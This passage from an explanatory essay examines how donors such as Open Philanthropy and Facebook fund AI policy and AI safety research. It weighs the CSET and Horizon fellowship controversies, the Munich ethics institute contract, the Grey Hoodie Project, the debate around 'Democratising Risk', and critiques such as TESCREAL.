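The centre may have had more influence through the people who left it than through its papers. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there he hired Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The news outlet Semafor called Buchanan one of the main architects of the Biden administration's attempt to restrict chip exports.

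Before Buchanan left, CSET had published research that mapped the semiconductor supply chain and identified manufacturing equipment that China could not easily replace. The centre says this work informed the thinking of more than one administration. If so, some of the influence attributed to Buchanan may have come from research that officials could have read even if he had stayed.

The arrangement used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows the government to borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month. No donor therefore paid for his time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded most of the centre he came from.

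The Washington Examiner also reported a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later supported chip controls, but the letter the newspaper mentions dates from 2025, more than two years after the main controls of October 2022, so it is evidence that the company liked the policy but not that it had asked for it. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

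### Politico's account of the network

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and described the influence as covert. Critics in Politico's report feared that the network would turn Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

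The claim about money is largely correct. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for that year's fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate non-profit, took over the programme and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The word "covert" is harder to defend, at least for the first group, because Open Philanthropy published the names of its first 15 fellows and where they would work, although people who met a fellow in a Senate office might still not have known who was paying.

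CSET and Horizon also have personal ties. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. CSET took Horizon fellows too. But most of the people in Politico's story were Horizon fellows rather than former CSET staff. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubt the ideas of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

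The claim about policy has much less support. A fellow in Blumenthal's office could have helped write the licensing plan, but nobody has shown that one did. Senator Ted Cruz went further in 2024, writing to federal agencies that large AI companies were using such staff to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". Licences could reduce competition, because large companies can more easily pay lawyers and testers. Chip controls fit his claim less well, because they cost Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies, sales in China.

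Chip controls are also a poor test of who influenced whom. Many effective altruists want them because they fear what advanced AI could do, while others in Washington want them because they fear China's military. Either group could have influenced an official who supports the controls.

### What CSET works on

CSET's own research does not fit the description of a network preoccupied with distant dangers. Its annual report for 2025 describes seven teams:

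| Team | Main subjects in 2025 | Closest link to extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Chinese military contracts, US military use of AI | None described |
| CyberAI | AI and hacking, open models | AI-run cyberattacks |
| Biotech | Biological threats, medical research | Bioterrorism |
| Data | Chip supply chains, maps of research | None described |
| Governance | AI laws in the US, the EU and China | Rules for the most advanced models |
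| Workforce | AI and cybersecurity jobs, immigration | None described |
| Peer Watch | Chinese technology transfer | China's pursuit of human-level AI |

In the centre's annual report, the descriptions of five of the seven teams mention China. None of the teams works mainly on human extinction, although four touch on something that could become very dangerous. The report covers only selected work, so these figures can't replace a count of all the centre's papers. For instance, it omits a long-running series by Toner and others on how machine learning systems fail. The centre has also given grants for technical research on making AI systems behave as intended.

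The four reports that the centre featured for 2023, the year of Politico's story, covered investment in China, technology companies in the Ukraine war, how to classify the harm AI already does, and what the American and Chinese militaries buy. CSET also surveyed more than 400 AI researchers that year and reported that a shortage of skilled people limited progress more than a shortage of computing power did. The finding was awkward for those who hoped to govern AI mainly by controlling computing power, an approach popular among the centre's allies.

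Any attempt by Open Philanthropy to steer CSET towards its own concerns had limited success. In 2019 the funder complained that Washington thought too much about technological superiority, but in April 2025 CSET held its first spring symposium under the title "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

### The replies

In 2022, Open Philanthropy took applications for fellows itself and called them "our fellows", and its programme trained them and matched them with host organisations. This does not fit its statement to Politico, reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", though the statement may be true of the fellows Horizon chose. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. In the Chronicle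 of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, its founder relayed a comparison of Horizon to a dating app, since it introduces people who have not found each other.

CSET does not appear to have answered Politico directly. Under its published policy, its analysis must be independent and the centre does not lobby or advocate for policies, although its researchers may assess what would improve security. Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts apply to the centre. Staff must also declare outside interests to their managers, who review the declarations twice a year and can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. The declarations are kept in an internal register, so readers cannot check how well managers use them.

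Assessing a policy can come close to advocating for or against it. In 2025 three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill, a newspaper read by lawmakers, that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot" by banning state AI laws. They plainly wanted Congress to vote against the ban. Their argument was about innovation and national security, and most of the large AI developers would have preferred fewer state laws.

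Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote "Decoding Intentions", an October 2023 paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Its premise is that others learn something from a promise only if whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. A company that publicly commits to a delay meets that test, unlike one that just says "trust us". The paper used OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as examples. The press reported that the paper had become a source of tension between the board and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the board briefly removed him that November.

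Murdick told Axios (2023) that the authors had mainly been looking at governments, and said of the centre's work in general, "We don't have an ideology when we start a piece". The episode counts against the idea that CSET protects large AI companies, since its paper apparently annoyed the head of one. But an OpenAI director had co-written the paper, which compared OpenAI with a competitor, and the centre's conflict rules are meant to catch that sort of overlap.

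### Since 2023

Blumenthal's licensing plan has not become law. The Trump administration rescinded one of Biden's rules on chip exports, despite a letter from Anthropic supporting the controls. Other restrictions survived, and in November 2025 Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC that American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment were still holding back China's chipmakers. The network's preferred policies have therefore lasted best where they had other supporters, including people who simply wanted to keep China behind.

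Its opponents have also become much better funded. The AI industry set up political campaign groups with more than $100 million in 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. One of the main groups, backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns against AI laws. In 2023, critics had expected attention to long-term risk to distract Congress from regulating the companies. By 2025, companies and investors were spending about as much to oppose regulation directly as Open Philanthropy had given CSET since it opened.

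The risks look less distant than they did. In summer 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject it said was largely missing from policy debate. By the time it published the results in January 2026, leading companies were already using their systems to speed up their research. The centre planned to do more work on the most advanced AI in 2026. *Helen Toner*, published by CSET, records Toner's interviews that year on AI systems that resist control or harm real people.

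Horizon's fellows are still in Congress too. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had one in his office when he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Senators later added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape his bill and got no answer.

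## Facebook's funding of an AI ethics institute in Munich

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) started with company funding, unlike GovAI, which refuses company donations, and CSET, which accepts some. In January 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, promised the institute $7.5 million over five years, a sum the university gave as €6.5 million. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019), Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the company's director of applied machine learning, called this "initial" funding and said the institute would look for other backers.

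Facebook needed good publicity after admitting in April 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had gained access to the data of up to 87 million users. At a technology conference in Munich, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the gift to a TUM vice-president and to Christoph Lütge, who became the institute's director. Lütge has degrees in business informatics and philosophy and had held an endowed chair in business ethics at TUM since 2010. He also belonged to AI4People, a European expert group that Facebook said it worked with.

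Facebook promised the institute $7.5 million over five years, an average of $1.5 million a year. That would pay for 15 researchers at an assumed cost of $100,000 a year each. Bloomberg's *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM* wrongly describes this as an endowment. An endowment of that size would pay about $300,000 a year indefinitely, at a payout of 4 per cent.

TUM put the institute inside its Munich Center for Technology in Society, set up in 2012. The centre already had 58 researchers, four professorships and 13 administrators, according to the Bavarian science ministry's answer to a question in the state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). TUM planned to add researchers and a managing director. The IEAI therefore joined a centre where philosophers and sociologists already worked on technology, and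 it was small enough for the centre to absorb. The institute opened in October 2019. Two years later, TUM merged the centre into a new School of Social Sciences and Technology, and the institute became one of the school's labs.

### What the university promised

Facebook was supporting the institute "without further specifications", according to the Technical University of Munich's *Facebook supports research at TUM* (2019). When the institute opened, it stressed that the gift came with no conditions or expectations, the technology magazine Computable reported. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Lütge said there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. He also said that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory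 board.

Facebook described a slightly larger role for itself, saying it expected to "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which it thought would make them more "actionable and impactful". Lütge replied that researchers would share opinions with Facebook, "but with others too". Commenting on a proposal is weaker than vetoing it, but researchers who hear a donor's opinion before they start may take it into account.

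Verena Osgyan, an opposition Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked about the institute's independence in January 2019 and about the exact wording of the contract in July. The science ministry answered the second question in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The ministry did not have the text of the contract, but it said that any influence by Facebook was ruled out, relying on what TUM had told it, and that it had no concerns.

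The federal government told members of the Left party that it had no information about the agreement, that accepting the money was the university's own decision, and that private funding does not call academic independence into question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). When the members asked whether TUM could have paid for such an institute with federal money, the government said it did not know, although it had just set aside €500 million for its AI strategy.

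Neither ministry's answer is independent evidence that the institute was free of influence, because the Bavarian ministry passed on the university's assurance and the federal ministry had nothing to check.

### What the agreement said

Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University and a critic of company-funded research, later described the agreement in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The headline called it a revealing secret contract. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on press accounts of it. Three of the reported terms matter most:

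- Facebook would pay in instalments.
- It could stop paying without giving a reason.
- The agreement named Lütge as director, and TUM needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint anyone else.

None of these terms specifies what researchers must study or conclude, so TUM could truthfully say that Facebook had set no requirements for the research. But each could affect the research without instructions from Facebook.

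Paying in instalments keeps part of the money at risk. If Facebook paid in five equal parts, $4.5 million was still outstanding after the second payment. If the institute's managers thought that a paper on Facebook's advertising business would raise the chance of a cut-off by 10 percentage points, publishing it would have an expected cost of $450,000, or four and a half years of a researcher's time at the salary assumed above. A paper on self-driving cars would carry no such cost, so the managers might choose it even if they were wrong about how Facebook would react.

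The donor's freedom to stop paying without giving a reason makes this worse. If a contract lists the grounds for ending payment, such as fraud or a failure to hire, researchers know that an unwelcome finding is not among them. Without such a list, they have to guess what the donor will tolerate. It would also be hard to show that a company had stopped paying because of a particular paper.

The clause on the director mainly affected who got the post. Facebook knew before it paid that Lütge would run the institute, and TUM could not replace him with someone the company distrusted. The clause did not let Facebook dismiss him, and it may even have protected him from his own university. Lütge saw nothing wrong with companies funding research to improve their reputations, provided the research also did some good. That view is defensible, and he may have held it long before he dealt with Facebook.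 But a director who objected to such funding would probably not have been acceptable to the company, or have wanted the job. Under Oxford's rules, by contrast, only the university chooses the candidates.

In his best defence, Lütge told Times Higher Education that the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, not new permanent professorships, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant and less afraid of antagonising Facebook. He is right that a university with permanent salaries to cover would find it harder to lose a donor. But the instalments create a similar pressure during the first grant, because temporary researchers need the next payment to finish their work. Lütge was in a safer position because he already had a chair.

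### Reputation

Critics could argue that Facebook benefited from the funding without showing that the company had influenced the research. Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, pointed out that major German news outlets had reported Facebook's commitment to AI ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it. She thought this was a cheap image campaign. Kreiss accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing department. Lütge called the arrangement a "win-win situation".

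Other researchers were more cautious. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, who had worked with Lütge, warned about "ethics washing", in which a company tries to avoid regulation by claiming to behave ethically, but said she did not know enough about the institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, welcomed industry money for ethics but said it should not count as "absolution". Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist in Munich, was concerned but trusted the university.

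Lütge acknowledged that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to help avoid regulation, but said Facebook had made clear that it was happy to accept government oversight. He also warned that the company could not fund the institute and then ignore its findings, though the reported terms of the agreement did not require Facebook to act on them.

### Did the money change the research?

There is no public record of Facebook blocking a project, asking for a change to a paper or threatening to withhold an instalment. This is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because the clauses would work by discouraging researchers from proposing certain projects.

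Much of the institute's early work had little to do with Facebook's business. Computable listed self-driving vehicles and legal questions among its first subjects, and Lütge co-wrote a paper on how such vehicles should distribute risk among road users. The institute's press list, *Press Resources & Downloads*, includes an article in Porsche's newsroom and a talk on AI in health care. The institute could have been avoiding subjects closer to Facebook, but there are innocent explanations. Munich is a centre of the car industry, TUM is strong in engineering, and Lütge had recently been appointed to the federal ethics commission on automated driving.

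One of the institute's projects studied online firestorms, which are sudden waves of outrage on social networks, and how to predict and reduce them. The subject is relevant to Facebook but more comfortable for the company than how it ranks posts or sells advertising. A fair test of whether the funding affected the institute's choice of research would compare its full list of projects with that of a similar group without Facebook funding, but nobody appears to have done this.

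The five-year funding period ended in 2024. It is not clear whether Facebook paid every instalment, whether it renewed its support as Meta, or who has been the institute's main funder since. A published list of funders with amounts and dates, like the records Open Philanthropy kept of its own grants, would answer most of these questions. Without one, readers also cannot tell whether the institute's work changed after the original money ran out.

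### The Grey Hoodie Project

Wider studies are more useful than a single institute for judging how common such ties are. The best known is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School. They compared how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did.

For the statistical part, they searched the CVs and websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 companies, including Facebook, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 83 of the 135 professors who worked on AI. Of those 83, 48 (58 per cent) had received money, such as a grant or fellowship, from at least one of the companies.

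The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the 52 missing professors had company money, to 74 per cent, if all of them did. Professors with industry grants may be more likely to list their funding, since a grant is an achievement, in which case 58 per cent is too high.

The Abdallas also looked at a smaller group who had written about AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could trace, 19 had received company money, again 58 per cent. On a broader measure that included past jobs, internships and support during a doctorate, 32 of the 33, or 97 per cent, had some financial tie. Because this measure counts a summer internship the same as a large grant to a laboratory, it is better evidence that most of these academics had some connection with the industry than that the industry controlled them.

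### The comparison with tobacco

In the 1950s, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by setting up a body to fund research. Many of the scientists it paid did sound work, but much of that work was on other possible causes of disease. The companies could then point to their support for science while claiming that the question was still open.

The Abdallas argued that technology companies use academic funding to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to affect which questions scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics to promote. The Munich gift clearly fits the aim of looking socially responsible. The reported contract also made it possible for Facebook to affect which questions researchers asked, but there is no evidence that it did.

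The Abdallas compared the strategies of tobacco and technology companies, not their products, so it does little to weaken their argument that cigarettes kill people who use them as intended while AI has many benefits. A stronger objection is that they had no documents showing the intent behind funding for AI ethics. In the tobacco case, lawsuits forced companies to release internal documents showing that they had set out to create doubt about research they knew to be sound. Technology companies also have ordinary reasons to pay computer scientists, since they use the results and hire the students.

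The study's main limitation is that it counts ties but does not compare what funded and unfunded professors published. It therefore cannot show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

Later studies have partly filled this gap. Max Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) looked for industry funding in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020. This is much lower than the Abdallas' 58 per cent because they counted anyone who had ever taken industry money, rather than the papers it funded. The lower figure gives a better idea of how much research the companies directly pay for.

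Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) studied social media research, which is closer to Facebook's business. They found that half of the papers in top journals had ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Papers with ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform features. This could be because company money steers researchers away from awkward questions, or because companies prefer to work with people who already study other things.

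### Who could stop the money

Donors behind the philanthropic awards described earlier had influence mostly when they chose whom to fund and whether to renew. According to Kreiss, Facebook could also stop paying at any point before the last instalment, for any reason and without explaining why.

Open Philanthropy also held back part of its 2018 award to FHI, but it released that money as FHI hired people, and the payments did not depend on what those people published. A donor could not withdraw a gift that Oxford had already accepted. Philanthropic donors could still decline to give again, and an institute that depended on them had reason to worry about that as each award neared its end.

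Most of the philanthropic agreements are as private as the one in Munich. Open Philanthropy published the size and purpose of its grants but usually not the contracts, some of which may also have let it end payments early.

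## Does dependence on a few donors narrow the research?

Critics of existential-risk research often say that its donors have narrowed what it studies and concludes. Their argument has four steps:

1. A few donors supply most of the money.
2. Researchers' jobs depend on those donors giving again.
3. Researchers therefore pick topics, or soften conclusions, to suit the donors.
4. As a result, the field reaches a narrower range of conclusions than it would with other funding.

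The claims about money and jobs are largely true of the field, though less so of some university centres. The evidence that researchers hold back comes mostly from what they have said about themselves and each other. The field could also have narrowed without anyone holding back, if donors funded people who already agreed with them.

### Who supplies the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the best recent figures on philanthropic spending on AI safety, only part of which goes to university research. Manifund, itself a small funder, compiles the figures from grant lists, job advertisements and private messages, and many are estimates.

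| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
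| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Excluding $85 million from a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks in general lowers the 2025 share to 67 per cent. The true share could also be higher, because Coefficient does not publish all its grants. The table leaves out governments, companies and some smaller donors, and it counts some money twice where one funder gives to another.

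Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

The fall to 54 per cent makes the field look more diverse than it is, because several funders in the table draw on the same fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026. The funds differ more in who chooses the grants than in who donates, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time recommenders and Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators of its own.

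University centres vary widely in how much they depend on a single donor. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money for Georgetown's CSET, but FHI relied mainly on the Oxford Martin School until 2016, and the Cambridge centres have had a wider mix of funders. Criticism of donor influence therefore applies more strongly to CSET, or to FHI after 2017, than to CSER.

### How secure the jobs are

Most researchers at these centres have had short contracts that end when the grant does, although tenured professors such as Stuart Russell can displease a donor without losing their salaries.

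Researchers can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to what they write. By Manifund's count, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individuals, made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026. The FTX Future Fund shut down within a year of opening. Researchers who have seen this happen have good reason to stay on good terms with the remaining donors.

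In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the unpaid part of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, days after announcing the grant. It said that his public statements were "contrary to the values" of the fund. Wentworth does not work at a university, and the fund objected to his statements rather than his research, but donors in this field can evidently withdraw money over what a recipient says in public. The company that runs the fund's grant rounds has also said it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and researchers have to guess what that covers.

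Having several funders protects a researcher only if the funders decide separately. Suppose a critical paper gives each funder a 10 per cent chance of refusing the researcher's next application, and any one of them could pay the salary. With one funder, the researcher has a 10 per cent chance of losing the job. With three who decide independently, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If the three consult each other and always agree, the chance is 10 per cent again.

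Funders and researchers in this field know each other well. Andrew Critch, who works part-time at Berkeley's CHAI, is one of two board members of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. In 2026 the company asked CHAI and eight other organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company says these opinions were not binding.

### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, two researchers at these centres published a critique of their own field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since it began. They say the approach combines three beliefs:

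- Transhumanism, the view that it would be good for people to become, or give way to, radically enhanced beings.
- Total utilitarianism, which says to maximise the total amount of well-being, so that a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one.
- Strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present in many of today's choices.

Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold all three of these beliefs, yet the field's central definition depends on them. They do not try to show that the beliefs are false. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach technological maturity. If people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would fall into the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter accept consequentialism,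 the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, according to a survey Cremer and Kemp cite.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. Its best-known books go through a list of hazards and assess whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study ordinary disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are and whether the response could make things worse. A list of separate hazards would miss how disasters can combine. One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles may look fairly safe on their own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long, the warming they had masked would return quickly, and the two disasters together could be much worse than either alone.

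Cremer and Kemp's last main objection is that someone who thinks humanity must develop advanced technology to fulfil its potential has little reason to consider stopping a dangerous one. They point out that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on safe AI instead of a halt or delay. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are best, and they want the public to have more say in which risks are worth taking.

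The paper mentions money mainly in a footnote, which lists donations from Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy. It also says that the techno-utopian worldview appears to "resonate with key funders". It does not argue that funding caused the field to adopt that worldview, and the history it gives suggests that funding did not. In 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed and long before Open Philanthropy did, Bostrom published two of the three papers it treats as the clearest statements of the approach.

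### The dispute over publishing it

Cremer made the accusation about funding separately, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum announcing the paper. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They had argued with colleagues about whether to publish it and whether funders would then turn against them and their institutions. The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it.

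According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. They told her privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, though she wrote that she did not know whether they were right. Other readers thanked her for the paper but said they would not have dared to write it, and some who agreed with it asked her not to mention their names.

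She also reported that many effective altruists had read the drafts carefully, disagreed politely and improved the argument. Some reviewers objected that the field was already intellectually diverse, or that a techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant. Others accused the pair of poor scholarship and bad intentions.

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied under Cremer's post. He said it pained him that people had discouraged her from publishing, and he offered to help find money for anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. Cremer had asked for larger changes, including breaking up the big funding bodies and protecting whistle-blowers. His offer does not meet those demands, because critics who accept it still depend on the people they are criticising.

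In September 2024 *Democratising Risk* appeared again, as the 50-page second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). The listing describes Cremer as a doctoral student at Oxford and Kemp as a fellow at an institute for advanced study at the University of Notre Dame. Both still had academic positions almost three years later, and the field had given their criticism a prominent place in a collection of its own work.

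There is also no sign that funders punished the researchers' employers. The Future of Life Institute gave CSER $1 million in 2023, although a footnote in the paper had named the institute and its donors. FHI did close, but its trouble with Oxford had started before the paper came out.

The dispute is therefore good evidence that researchers feared retaliation from funders, but weak evidence that any occurred. Fear alone could still make researchers hold back, even if it is unfounded. The reviewers' motives are also hard to separate, since someone may think a paper is weak and also worry about its effect on next year's grant. The record is lopsided too, because Cremer and Kemp went ahead with their paper, while anyone who abandoned a similar one left nothing to read.

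Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to support their claim that one approach dominates. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's main papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative had 24. Much of the difference is because Bostrom's papers were older, at about 19 and eight years compared with three. His gained about 39 citations per paper per year, and the alternative gained about eight. Bostrom still leads by about five to one, but people may cite a definition in order to reject it, as Cremer and Kemp do.

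### Anonymous critics

In January 2023, after the collapse of FTX, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a long critique. They wrote that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, which uses the movement's own vocabulary to suggest small improvements, but that people who questioned its basic methods or leading figures risked losing funding. They accepted that funders were sincere in asking for disagreement, but found it hard to trust the invitation because grantmakers had such similar backgrounds and opinions and knew each other so well.

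A 2022 contest offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism. One entry warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won nothing. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The judges may have had sound reasons to prefer other entries, but this one concerned a real danger that the movement's main institutions had missed.

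Outsiders cannot check most of what an anonymous group says about its members' experiences, but the critique shows that others shared Cremer and Kemp's fears.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, looked at the same community from outside. She had met its members at events around Berkeley as a graduate student and thought of them as a tight group on the edge of the field. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving that group large sums. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to know what the money would do. She published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy.

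The study is qualitative. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards for the field, describes it as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe four mechanisms that sustain it:

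- Online community-building brings in newcomers, often students, through web forums and career advice.
- AI forecasting produces estimates about future AI that people outside the community can quote.
- AI safety research circulates quickly, often on forums and without peer review, so members build on each other's work within days or weeks.
- Prize competitions pay for answers to questions that the sponsors have chosen.

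Donors can influence all four without telling any researcher what to conclude. Ahmed gave Hendrix the example of computer science professors who used Future Fund money to skip a term's teaching. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donor believed, so they cannot have been trying to please the donor by matching those beliefs. But they still spent a term on a subject the donor had chosen.

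A study of this kind can show that such practices exist and how they reinforce each other, but not how common they are or what the field would have concluded with other funding. The team's way of choosing subjects also favoured people who depend on donors, because it started from a donor's grants. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says they began by looking at the Future Fund to see who did AI safety work.

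Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine rival groups, such as researchers on AI bias, in any depth, so readers cannot tell whether the AI safety community is more closed than other small academic fields. The rival groups have their own donors, and more than half of the AI ethics authors whose funding the Grey Hoodie Project could trace had taken money from technology companies. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the view that human-level AI is the key to solving all social problems attracts far more funding than work on AI's everyday harms, but she gives no figures.

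### Stanford and "TESCREAL"

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that Open Philanthropy had given over $1.5 million to two Stanford professors to start a programme on existential risk. The programme supported student research and a campus AI safety club. Tiku argued more broadly that a few wealthy donors were recruiting students at elite universities to work on a danger that many AI researchers considered speculative.

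The strongest objection is that recruiting people to a new subject does not narrow a university's research. Stanford has many AI researchers, and $1.5 million could not have displaced their work. The two professors had careers outside AI and did not owe their jobs to the donor. The programme also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The money probably had more effect on the students, because a small grant or paid fellowship can determine what someone works on for years.

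The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader argument in another *First Monday* paper from 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They see these as one bundle of ideas with roots in eugenics, and think it explains why companies are trying to build human-level AI. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation. On this account, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the movement before large investors arrived.

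The main objection is that the label covers both people racing to build advanced AI and people who want governments to stop it. Tallinn's stated priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Torres answers that even the most worried members want such AI eventually and only think humanity is not ready. That may be true of many of them, but a government deciding on a ban now would get very different advice from the two camps. An idea's origins also do not show whether it is correct.

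If Gebru and Torres are right about the history, the ideas came first, and both the companies and the donors adopted them later. That would weaken the claim that donors distorted the research.

Both *First Monday* papers appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed each other's work. The editors told Hendrix that other venues had rejected several of the issue's papers, partly because reviewers found them too negative about the computing community. Readers may therefore want more independent checks on the papers. The editors' account also suggests that critics can have trouble publishing in fields where effective altruist donors are not the main funders.

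### Donors with shares in AI companies

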